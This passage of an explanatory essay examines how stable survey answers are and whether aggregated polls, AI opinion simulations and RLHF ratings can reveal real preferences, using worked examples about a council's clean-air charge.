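The last three rows depend partly on how each country ran the survey. The surveys in Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody as unaware of AI, which may reflect the translation or the answer options rather than universal awareness. People who say "don't know" may have heard of AI but be undecided. How researchers treat this answer changes the estimated share of people who can evaluate AI by as much as 32 percentage points in one country.

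A question that asks whether AI is good or bad has no suitable answer for people with mixed views, who may be common. In research that Flanders and Nungsari review, Schepman and Rodway found that people can hold positive and negative attitudes to AI at the same time. A radiographer who expects AI to detect more cancers and to eliminate her job has to choose "good" or "bad", or say that she doesn't know.

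Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer about AI overall and among the leading predictors in every country, which suggests that many people judge AI by a broader attitude. But the survey asked about science and technology in question 118 and about AI in question 121, so people probably answered the two close together, and some may have based their opinion of AI on what they had just said about science. Broader sets of values predicted answers less well. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, the share of favourable answers ranged only from 49 to 62 percent.

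Opinions on how to govern AI show a clear gap between broad concern and specific choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People in every country strongly agreed that AI requires regulation. Respondents then chose between pairs of invented proposals, which differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were international or national.

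| Overall preference | Gap in support | Results by country |
|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12 points | Clear in six countries, not statistically significant in China |
| Government over companies | About 3 points | Clear in China, Germany, the UK and the US; slightly reversed in Brazil; no clear preference in India or South Africa |
| International over national rules | About 3 points | Clear in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK; reversed in China; no clear preference in the US |

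A gap of 12 points means that people chose proposals putting safety first about 56 percent of the time and those putting innovation first about 44 percent of the time. But in some pairs both proposals had the same aim, so choices between them can't show which aim people preferred. If the researchers assigned the aims independently and with equal odds, people chose safety over innovation in about 62 percent of the pairs where the aims differed. By the same calculation, they chose government over companies only about 53 percent of the time.

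A result of 53 percent for government control could come from a public split into two firm camps of almost equal size, or from one in which 6 percent always want government control and the other 94 percent choose at random. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policies, especially in the United States, do not match what citizens want. Their evidence is much stronger on safety than on who should regulate AI or at what level. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint, which suggests that many people would accept almost any reasonable form of regulation.

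The preference for safety was similar whether the proposals concerned AI at work, in policing or in war, but the preference for government control disappeared for proposals about the workplace. Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a serious risk, and was unrelated to political ideology or to trust in government or technology firms. People therefore don't seem to be copying an established party position, which could make their answers more independent but might also make them less stable.

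### General leanings and specific rules

Neither of these AI surveys shows whether individuals hold stable opinions, because each interviewed people only once. Repeating them with new samples wouldn't help, because a national percentage can stay steady while many people change their minds in opposite directions. In the Dutch surveys, for example, average grades barely differed between 2004 and 2005, even though individuals' grades were unstable within minutes.

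These cases probably show that many people have fairly stable general leanings towards new technologies, but much less stable opinions on specific designs and rules. People have had time to settle their attitudes to science, risk and authority, which existed before AI and come up in many other contexts. They have little to draw on when asked who should audit an AI company. Lauderdale and colleagues found something similar for older political issues, where people's answers were more stable on the direction of policy than on how far it should go.

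This is an inference, since none of these studies compared the stability of general and specific opinions about a technology in the same people. A general leaning may also concern something other than the technology. If Anna calls AI good for humanity because she is optimistic about science, her answer could stay the same for years but reveal little about her view of AI. She might also agree in every survey that the council should regulate its AI cameras, yet give different answers on whether it should delete the images after a day or a month. The council could reasonably take her agreement as support for having some rule, but it would need better evidence to treat her answer about deletion as her choice of rule.

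### Testing whether opinions on AI have become firmer

People may form firmer opinions about AI as they use it and hear more about it. To test this, researchers could ask a panel the same questions about AI twice, three months apart, and then repeat the exercise a year later with a new panel. If 30 percent of the first panel changed sides and only 20 percent of the second did, opinions would probably have become firmer. Using new people the second time would keep researchers from mistaking the effects of repeated interviews for a change in public opinion.

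The questions should range from whether AI is good for humanity to whether a particular rule should apply to a particular use, because opinions might become firmer on one and not the other. Researchers could also show a random half of each panel a good argument against their first answer before asking again, since firmer opinions should resist such arguments better. The surveys by Flanders and Nungsari and by Lundgren and Tallberg provide neither kind of evidence.

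Opinions on AI could become less stable on average even as fewer people say "don't know." Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people have an opinion on AI in the first year, and 20 percent of them change sides over three months. A year later, another 200 people have heard enough about AI to answer but choose at random, so half of them change sides over three months. Then 120 + 100 = 220 of the 800 people who answer will change sides, and the share who do so will have risen from 20 to 27.5 percent.

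## Whether aggregation yields a stable public opinion

Average opinion can be steady even when individual answers are not, as in the Dutch surveys on carbon storage. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, found a similar contrast in American polls going back to 1935. They collected 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice. On 58 percent of these, public opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points. Of the significant changes, 44 percent were smaller than 10 points. Opinion also seldom swung back and forth. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal such swings, only 31 (18 percent) showed them.

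In their 1992 book *The Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro conclude that collective opinion is real even if many individual opinions are not. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, every two-sided question would split evenly, but many questions produce lopsided majorities. Answers to related questions also fit together, and most changes in opinion make sense in light of events. For example, during a recession fewer Americans want to spend money on the space programme.

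### How errors could cancel

Page and Shapiro offer two explanations for this stability. Random measurement errors cancel out across many people, and so do temporary changes of opinion in opposite directions. If Anna supports the city-centre charge but ticks "oppose" by mistake, someone else will probably make the opposite mistake. This argument has three premises:

- Errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another person's more likely. A misleading headline that thousands of people read would break this premise.
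- Errors are balanced between the two sides.
- There is a real signal beneath the errors, because enough people have opinions for the poll to detect.

The argument for aggregation also draws on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 55 percent chance of judging correctly whether a proposed charge would benefit the city. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. Miller (1996) likewise argues that voters may have good reason to stay poorly informed and that the electorate may still perform rather well.

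If 1,000 people judge independently and each has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. If they all copy the same newspaper, they are no more reliable than the newspaper. Page and Shapiro found that statements by commentators and experts in the media were associated with large changes in opinion. They also suspect that American news is biased towards the status quo and the party in power, so the public can respond sensibly to what it hears and still be misled.

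### When the majority is right and when it is reversed

A simple formula shows what happens when some people guess. Let r be the share of respondents who have an opinion, s the share of them who support the charge, and g the share of guessers who tick "support". If everyone with an opinion reports it correctly, then:

observed support = r × s + (1 − r) × g

| | Have an opinion (r) | Support among them (s) | Support among guessers (g) | Poll result |
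|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessers split evenly | 30% | 80% | 50% | 24 + 35 = 59% |
| Guessers lean towards support | 30% | 30% | 60% | 9 + 42 = 51% |

If people without opinions guess and split evenly, the poll still shows the right majority, however many of them there are, but makes it look smaller than it is. Suppose 30 percent of respondents have opinions, and 80 percent of those are in favor. With the other 70 percent split evenly, the poll shows 59 percent in favor, which is 9 points above half instead of 30.

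Guessers who lean to one side can make a poll show the wrong majority. In the bottom row, 70 percent of people with an opinion oppose the charge, but the poll shows a narrow majority in favour. A lean of this size is plausible, since British respondents supported the fictitious Monetary Control Bill by two to one.

A larger sample doesn't help, because it reduces only the error from interviewing just some people. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the council would treat 51 percent as too close to call. With 100,000, the margin is about 0.3 points, and the council would be confident of a majority that doesn't exist among people with opinions. Repeating the poll doesn't help either. If the question's wording makes guessers lean towards support, it will probably do so every time, and the 51 percent will look like a stable public opinion.

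The council could calculate s if it knew r and g, but small errors in those figures could change the result substantially. If r is 30 percent, an error of 5 points in g would change the estimate of s by about 12 points.

### What happens when people have to choose

*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,810 Americans that tested whether making people choose a side pulls results towards an even split. The researchers asked everyone about eight policies but offered "don't know" to only half of the sample. That half chose "don't know" or skipped the question 15 percent of the time. The other half could also skip questions, but skipped only 10 of 19,240.

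Among people who took a side, the balance of opinion differed between the two halves by an average of 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The largest difference was 3 points, on vaccine mandates. These results are encouraging for pollsters who want to measure the overall balance of opinion on familiar issues.

The results differed for the 18 percent of people who knew least about politics. When they had to choose, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax, a tax on inherited wealth, but only 39 percent of those who took a side wanted to keep it if "don't know" was an option. Answers on infrastructure, abortion and transgender military service shifted in the same way by 5 to 7 points, though the shift on military service was not statistically significant. On three other issues, offering "don't know" didn't have the expected effect. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest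 that people may have answered those questions from whatever considerations came to mind, in which case their guesses need not have split evenly.

These estimates are rough because each version of the survey had only about 430 people in the least informed group. But they show how guessing can distort comparisons. On infrastructure and abortion, the choice of answer options changed whether the least or the best informed people appeared more supportive.

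### Simulating an informed public

In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus (2003) complains that researchers had widely accepted the cancellation argument but hardly tested it on survey data. He points out that political knowledge is both scarce and unevenly distributed. On 18 questions in a 1992 American election survey, the best informed quarter of people averaged 15.6 correct answers and the least informed quarter 2.5. If some groups know less than others, random answers will hide the less informed groups' opinions more.

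Althaus estimated the effect on polls by comparing measured opinion with a simulation of "fully informed" opinion. For the simulation, he built a statistical model of how people's answers vary with their political knowledge and social characteristics. He then used it to predict how each person would answer if they knew as much as the best informed people with similar characteristics. The following invented figures show a simple version for 500 tenants and 500 homeowners.

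| | Support among the well informed | Support among the poorly informed | Poll result | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 80 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 56% | 80% |
| Homeowners | 120 of 300 | 100 of 200 | 44% | 40% |
| Everyone | 200 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 50% | 60% |

Counting only the well informed would give 50 percent, because most of them are homeowners. The simulation gives 60 percent because it counts tenants at their true share, half of the public. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* describes a real imbalance of this kind. Well-informed people tend to be affluent and poorly informed people answer more randomly, so polls can overstate how economically conservative the public is.

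Althaus found that the public could look more progressive than its simulated counterpart on some issues and more conservative on others. In simulations of this kind, the overall result usually changes only modestly because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel, but it changes substantially on a significant minority of issues. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the shifts have cancelled on any particular issue.

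It is less clear whose opinion the simulation describes. None of the 400 poorly informed tenants has said what they would think if they knew more. The 100 well-informed tenants may support the charge for reasons that also led them to follow politics, such as belonging to a campaign for cleaner air. Kahan and colleagues found a similar problem with opinions about nanotechnology, since people who knew more about it probably had different values to begin with.

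The simulation's standard of information is also low. Althaus explains in *The Impact of Information Effects* (2003) that some theorists equate people's interests with the preferences they would have under perfect information, including what they would learn by living with each choice. Someone can know which party controls Congress and still be far from that standard. However, the simulated results broadly resemble those of deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue before answering. The simulation is therefore useful as a warning that a result depends on what people don't know, but it doesn't justify replacing the council poll's 50 percent with the simulated 60.

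### The people who say "don't know"

Polls can also mislead by leaving people out. Berinsky argues that some people decline to answer because their opinion might make them look bad. In his 2004 book *Silent Voices*, he uses the term "exclusion bias" for the distortion that results when polls miss the preferences of people who say they don't know. On racial integration, the missing opinions tend to be the socially unacceptable ones. On social welfare, they tend to come from economically disadvantaged people, who would be natural supporters of the welfare state but find it harder to form a consistent opinion on particular policies.

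Suppose a council polls 1,000 people who are evenly divided over a proposed clean-air charge, but 200 opponents say "don't know" because they are embarrassed to seem opposed to cleaner air. The poll will show 500 supporters among the 800 people who give an opinion, or 62.5 percent. The council can't correct this by giving more weight to opponents with similar incomes or ages, because it doesn't know that the people who said "don't know" are opponents.

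Weighting could correct a simpler imbalance. Suppose 70 percent of 400 poorer residents and 40 percent of 600 richer ones support the charge, so overall support is 52 percent. If 40 percent of the poorer group and 10 percent of the richer group say "don't know", whatever their opinion, the poll will show 49 percent support among those who give an opinion. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes would bring the result back to 52 percent.

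Both corrections assume that people who say "don't know" have opinions. Research on ambivalence and satisficing suggests that some do, but a researcher who assigns an opinion to all of them will invent some of those opinions. Making them choose an answer may add guesses to the result.

### When wording decides the result

Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, doubts that there is always a collective preference for a poll to find. He accepts that people have real values and beliefs but argues that they have "attitudes but not preferences". In his view, their attitudes are not complete or consistent enough to settle which policy they want, so the answer depends on how someone poses the question. He gives several American examples:

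| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 20–25% say it spends too little on "welfare" | 63–65% say it spends too little on "assistance to the poor" |
| A speech by a communist | 44–48% would "not allow" it | About half as many would "forbid" it |
| Communist reporters in the United States | 36% would let them in | 73% would, after a question about American reporters in Russia |

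Averaging many people's answers doesn't cancel out the effect of question wording, because the wording pushes many of them in the same direction. Stable results don't show which wording is right, either. The two questions on spending each gave nearly the same result in 1984, 1985 and 1986, but they pointed to opposite conclusions every year. Page and Shapiro compared answers to identical questions, so any lasting effect of wording would have looked like stable opinion in their data.

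Referendum results can also depend on wording. In 1997, voters in Houston rejected a ban on affirmative action in city contracts and hiring by 55 to 45 percent. Polls suggested that they would have approved a measure with the same legal effect if it had been worded as a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment". Bartels sees no way to decide which wording would have revealed what voters really wanted. He also doubts that a few days of deliberation would settle such questions.

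His argument is strong where two fair wordings produce opposite majorities, as with spending. But he may be too quick to dismiss the possibility that people associate "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" with different programmes, in which case they could sincerely want more of one and less of the other. Wording can also change the results without leaving the public's preference undetermined. Fewer than half of Americans wanted to stop the communist's speech under either wording, so the wording changed the measured size of the minority but not which side was smaller.

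Even firm individual preferences may not add up to a collective one. Suppose a third of the city ranks the options, from best to worst, as the charge, a bus fare rise and a parking levy. Another third ranks them fare rise, levy, charge, and the rest rank them levy, charge, fare rise. Different two-thirds majorities then prefer the charge to the fare rise, the fare rise to the levy, and the levy to the charge. Page and Shapiro suspect that such cycles are rare in practice, but they acknowledge that researchers can't detect them with questions that offer only "favour or oppose".

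### Which claims a poll can support

A single percentage is accurate only if nearly everyone has an opinion or the guessers happen to divide in the same way as everyone else. It is easier to establish which side has the majority among people with an opinion. If 80 percent of respondents have one, any result above 60 percent means that most of that 80 percent support the charge, even if every guesser ticked "support". If only 30 percent have an opinion, the result would have to exceed 85 percent to show the same. The council would also need to find the same majority under several fair wordings.

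Polls can show the direction of a trend correctly even when each percentage is wrong. If the share of guessers and the way they lean stay the same, guesses add the same number of points to each poll. In the example with 30 percent support among people with opinions, a rise to 50 percent would move the poll from 51 to 57 percent, which is the right direction but much too small a change. But if the share with an opinion doubled to 60 percent and their support stayed at 30 percent, the poll would fall from 51 to 42 percent only because fewer people were guessing. A trend on a new subject, such as AI, is therefore harder to interpret than one on a subject people have known for decades.

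Comparisons between groups are reliable only if the groups have similar shares of guessers and those guessers lean the same way. Suppose that in each of two districts, 80 percent of people with an opinion support the charge, and guessers split evenly. If 90 percent of people in one district have an opinion and 30 percent in the other, the poll will show 77 percent support in the first and 59 percent in the second. Before treating this gap as a disagreement, the council should ask the same people again and compare how stable the answers are in each district.

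## What an AI system could infer about public opinion

The council has to ask people at least twice to compare how stable their answers are, and it can't do that for every decision. An AI aggregator could fill some of the gaps. It might use what Anna has said about traffic, money and politics to predict her answer to a question nobody has asked her about the charge. What the council learns from this prediction depends on what the system has inferred.

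### Four things a system might infer

| Target | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Her next answer | Anna will tick "support" in June | Compare it with her answer in June |
| Her stable leaning | Anna supports the charge on most occasions | Ask her several times |
| Her considerations | Anna cares about clean air and worries about small shops | See whether her answer changes when the facts about air or shops change |
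| Her answer under one procedure | Anna would vote for the charge in a referendum | Use that procedure |

A system can predict answers to a question on which nobody has an opinion. In the example of the fictitious Central Streets Order, a system with a record of who trusted the council would correctly predict 90 percent of the sides people took.

A system can also identify a person's leaning correctly and still mispredict their next answer. If Anna leans towards supporting the charge and says she supports it in 87 percent of surveys, a system that always predicts "support" will be wrong in the other 13 percent.

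Considerations are harder to infer because different reasons can produce the same answer. A system that knew only that two people vote for the mayor's party might correctly predict that both support the charge. But if one supports it because the mayor does and the other because of a son's asthma, only the first will change sides when the mayor drops the plan.

Predictions can also fail when the way of asking changes. A system that learned from the choices of the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment would correctly predict which bet he chose next, but it would be wrong about the prices he put on the bets.

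Even lasting preferences can differ in kind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A man may want to drive to work this morning and also value clean air. A system that inferred his opinion of the charge from his parking receipts might reach a different conclusion from one that used his letters to the local paper.

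### Software that votes for citizens

César Hidalgo has proposed an "augmented democracy" in which each citizen would have a software agent that could vote on far more questions than the citizen has time to study. In a 2024 test, Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo trained language models on Brazilians' choices about policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed each person backed every proposal from the candidate on their side. This suggests that the models picked up some of the opinions that don't follow party lines, which Lauderdale and colleagues found to be common.

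The test measured how well the models predicted other answers from the same exercise. It didn't show that people would make the same choices a month later or vote that way after a campaign.

A system that votes for people must also avoid making more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Such mistakes don't cancel out, because the same model makes them for everyone. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 residents support the charge and 520 oppose it. If the system wrongly counts 10 percent of the opponents as supporters and 5 percent of the supporters as opponents, it will cast 456 + 52 = 508 votes in favour. It will reverse the result even though it votes correctly for 92 percent of residents.

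### How well simulations predict answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can predict particular people's survey answers. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults in 2024, for about two hours each, about their lives and views. The participants then answered survey questions, and answered them again two weeks later. In the 2026 version of the study, the researchers gave the model Claude Opus 5.5 information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They scored it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, after removing 27 that overlapped with the interview.

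| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always picking the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

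Predicting a person's answers from their age, gender, race and politics was only about one point better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding what people had said about themselves in interviews improved the predictions much more. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

The researchers obtained the 75.2 percent by fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further) on other participants' answers to the same questions. A council could do this only if it had already polled many people about the charge. A standard statistical method with the same kind of training, but no language model or interviews, reached 72.6 percent.

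The interviews and survey answers didn't help the simulations predict how people would behave in games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the simulations did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone. After collecting the data and doing the first analyses, several of the researchers founded or took stakes in companies that develop simulations.

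Other researchers have had less success. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulations of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, mainly about personality, thinking skills and economic choices. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's answer, where 1 was a perfect match. The simulations averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations based on demographics alone and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only 0.20.

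The kind of information available probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted people's answers to a social survey partly from their other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that often had little connection to anything the person had been asked before. If so, the council would learn more about Anna's opinion of the charge from her views on bus lanes than from a long personality test.

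Peng and colleagues also found that the simulations' average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. By their estimate, a council could get about as close by asking ten randomly chosen people. Simulating more residents wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from the model.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) simulated members of a Dutch survey panel, using their earlier answers to predict their answers from 2023 onwards. On one set of questions, the best simulation matched 53.6 percent of a person's answers on average, compared with 47.8 percent for a model with no information about the person. The simulations did best on questions that most people answered alike and on people with common patterns of answers. They largely failed to reproduce the groups of respondents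 who gave similar answers. A system with these weaknesses would be of little use for finding a small issue public.

### Why retest agreement isn't always a ceiling

Some researchers calculate a simulation's "relative accuracy" by dividing its accuracy by the share of answers that people repeat when asked again. Peng and colleagues describe two earlier studies that reported relative accuracies of 85 and 88 percent. The best simulation without fine-tuning in the table above would score 72.8 / 79.5 = 92 percent. A score near 100 percent would mean that there is almost nothing left to learn about people's opinions only if nobody could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them.

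About 23 percent of people switch answers in both of the populations described earlier. One is made up of people who lean toward an answer, and the other is a mix of people with fixed opinions and people who answer as if tossing a coin. Here, a perfect predictor is one that has identified every person's leaning.

| | Everyone leans, p = 0.87 | 54% fixed, 46% toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest agreement | 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% | 54 + 23 = 77% |
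| Accuracy of a perfect predictor | 87% | 54 + 23 = 77% |

In the second population, a system that scores 77 percent has correctly identified every opinion people hold. In the first, a system with the same score has put 13 percent of people on the wrong side, and has done no better than copying one earlier answer from each person.

More generally, suppose a person supports the charge with probability p each time, independently of her other answers. The best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Two of her answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never larger than the best prediction's accuracy and equals it only when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. If answers are independent in this way, retest agreement is therefore the lowest score the best possible predictor could get, rather than the highest.

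People's two answers to the same question aren't fully independent, since memory raises the agreement between them and changes of mind lower it. Park and colleagues also interviewed people in the same wave as the survey they used for scoring, so a simulation could have picked up a mood that had passed by the second survey two weeks later. They report that the simulations ranked in the same order when scored against the second set of answers.

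Correcting for randomness in answers gives a better idea of how much a simulation has missed. On questions with ordered answers, the simulations based on interviews and survey answers correlated with people's own answers at 0.64. After Park and colleagues corrected for unreliability in both sets of answers, the correlation was 0.74. It would have been 1 if the simulations had recovered people's stable positions perfectly. Since 0.74² is about 0.55, they captured a little over half of the stable differences between people on a typical question. The correction has the same limitation as Achen's, because it treats people who answer at random as if they had a stable position in the middle.

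### A model's consistency and a person's opinion

When Park and colleagues ran these simulations twice for 200 people, the answers matched 95 percent of the time. The people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 80 percent of the time. The simulations' greater consistency does not show that people hold firmer opinions than they can express.

A language model given the same information and question twice will usually give the same answer. Suppose a woman has never thought about the charge and would answer at random. If the model rates "support" as slightly more likely for someone of her age and district, it may answer "support" for her every time. This consistency comes from the model and doesn't show that she has an opinion.

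In the same study, the researchers also ran the model 200 times with no information about any person. On a typical question, 98 percent of these runs gave the same answer, and on 83 percent of the questions all 200 did. These simulated respondents were more consistent than the real people, although they didn't represent anyone.

To find out whether the woman has an opinion, the council would have to ask her. Repeating the question to her simulation, or rewording it, only tests the model.

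### Opinions that fit together too well

People simulated by language models tend to have more coherent opinions than real people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three language models simulate real respondents to three American surveys, using each person's demographics, party and ideology. The simulated respondents' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real respondents' answers, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The simulated respondents looked like ideologues, unlike the public Converse described, whose opinions on different issues were only weakly related.

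Developers often try to make simulated people more varied by increasing the randomness of the model's answers, telling it that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weakened the correlations between issues mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. Suppose answers on two issues correlate at 0.3 among real people and 0.6 among simulated people, who always give the same answers when asked again. Adding enough randomness to cut the retest correlation for each issue from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the correlation between issues to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The simulated public would match the real one on this measure only because its answers had become less stable.

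This is close to what happened with one of the models. Among real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1 percent of answers switched sides. In the simulations that used the usual remedies, the figure was 14.9 to 18.1 percent. A council that ran such a simulation twice would see changes of opinion that hadn't happened. When the researchers made the simulated people answer consistently, their opinions again fitted together too well.

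Bang and colleagues propose giving each simulated person lasting differences from their party. They randomly assign a level of political engagement, a set of values, and specific issues on which the person is more liberal or conservative than others with similar politics. Simulated people with low engagement differ from their party more often. The researchers then adjust the answers to match published totals for the whole public and for each party. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, this one came closest to the real correlations in all six combinations of model and survey, though it was still further from them than a second sample of real people would be.

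This method may produce a more realistic public, but it can't show what any particular resident thinks, because the differences are random. It also can't settle whether unstable answers come from people having no opinion, because Bang and colleagues built one side of that debate into the simulation. They follow Achen in assuming that less engaged people have unusual but stable opinions.

Simulations reproduce the correlations between people's answers more closely when they use more information about those people. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between pairs of questions was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 in simulations based on demographics and 0.21 in those based on interviews and survey answers. Simulated answers can also be too coherent outside American politics. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 language models on a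 workplace survey, which they answered as Lithuanian employees, and found that their answers were too coherent and varied too little. The best model scored 0.81 on the study's measure of similarity to human data, while a statistical method with no language model scored 0.82.

### Inconsistent ratings used to train AI

AI developers also infer preferences from unstable answers when they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies that people rate highly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings don't reflect genuine preferences.

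Researchers found inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In one, a rater scored an identical reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, where raters scored how harmful requests were, a rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording. Among pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

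Less consistent raters also rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests.

The finding shows that a rule about whom to count can decide the result, but not that the filtered result is better. A rater who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have selected strict raters as well as those with firm views. The researchers say they don't know whether filtering would improve the trained models. A council that discarded inconsistent answers would face the same problem it had with weak opinions, since the people it removed might lean differently from those it kept.

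Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or giving less weight to ratings from people who seem to have no preference, and keeping constructed preferences but interpreting them cautiously. The two are hard to tell apart, and the researchers relied partly on the content of the rating task, assuming that a greeting gives people no basis for a stable preference. They also note that consistency checks can't detect when raters understand the question differently, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

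Raters are recruited to do a task, and nobody selects them to represent a city's voters. A council therefore can't use the 18.6 percent figure to estimate how often filtering would change a poll's result, though the figure is a good reason to check.

### What an honest system would report

A system should report probabilities instead of a single predicted answer for each person. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 residents a 60 percent chance of supporting a proposed charge. If it records the more likely answer for everyone, it will report unanimous support. Adding up the probabilities instead gives the expected number of supporters, 600.

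In the study by Park and colleagues, choosing the most likely answer exaggerated the results of one experiment on how power affects trust. In the simulations based on demographics, all 513 simulated people in one group chose a particular option, compared with 1 of 539 in the other. The real groups differed only modestly.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Park and colleagues asked the model for probabilities for 200 people and found them well calibrated, even in simulations based only on demographics. But calibration alone isn't very useful, since a forecaster can achieve it by predicting the overall split of answers for everyone. Compared with that forecast, the demographic simulations reduced the squared error by only 3 percent, while those with interviews and survey answers reduced it by 28 percent.

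An AI system's probabilities can be well calibrated without showing who has an opinion. Suppose it gives each of a city's 1,000 residents a 60 percent chance of supporting the charge. This would be calibrated if 600 residents always supported the charge and 400 always opposed it, or if every resident supported it 60 percent of the time. Residents asked twice would give the same answer 100 percent of the time in the first case and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time in the second. The council has to ask real residents the same question again to tell which case applies.

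A system should also abstain when it has little evidence, and it should be able to predict that a person has no opinion. However, abstentions can distort the total in the same way as "don't know" answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, the simulations were least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and those with the lowest incomes. These people's own answers also changed most over two weeks. A system that left out everyone whose answers were hard to predict would tend to leave out the poorest residents, so the council should ask them directly.

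For a decision on the charge, the system's report would include:

- the exact question and procedure it was predicting, such as a vote for or against a four-euro charge
- how many residents answered for themselves and how many answers it inferred
- the total of the probabilities, with a margin of error based on a random sample of residents who answered the same question
- how many people it abstained on, and how they differ from the rest
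- how often people in the sample gave the same answer a few months later

### The case for inference despite instability

Unstable answers are in some ways a reason to use inference, because a single answer is a poor guide to what a person thinks. If Anna's answer matches her underlying leaning 87 percent of the time, the majority of three independent answers would match it 95 percent of the time. A system that identified people's leanings from other evidence with 95 percent accuracy would therefore represent them better than one survey, and as well as three surveys.

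This is plausible for people who have lasting views on related subjects. Averaging many survey questions reveals stable positions that a single question misses, and a long conversation could give the system much more information. The system might also find a view that Anna can't express by ticking a box, such as support for the charge if residents are exempt. The council could test the system by asking a sample of residents the same question several times and comparing its predictions with the side each person usually took. Park and colleagues found that interview-based simulations were still 67.1 percent accurate when the model received only a random fifth of each transcript. The interviews might therefore not need to last two hours, and the council could use them for many decisions.

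Inference can also help before anyone votes. Jia and colleagues consider simulations most useful for designing surveys and testing early versions of questions. A council could use a simulation to find wordings that are likely to give different results, or to identify residents whose views are hard to predict so that staff can interview them. If a prediction is wrong at this stage, the council can correct it by asking people.

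The case is weakest for people who have no leaning. For the 46 percent who answer at random, other evidence would not improve on a guess, and a system that assigned each of them a side would be inventing opinions. Its predictions might also create opinions. In the choice-blindness experiments, people moved towards answers they had never given, especially after defending them. If software told Anna that she supports the charge and showed her the reasons, she might come to agree. To avoid this, the council should ask Anna for her own answer before showing her the prediction, and count her answer if the two differ.
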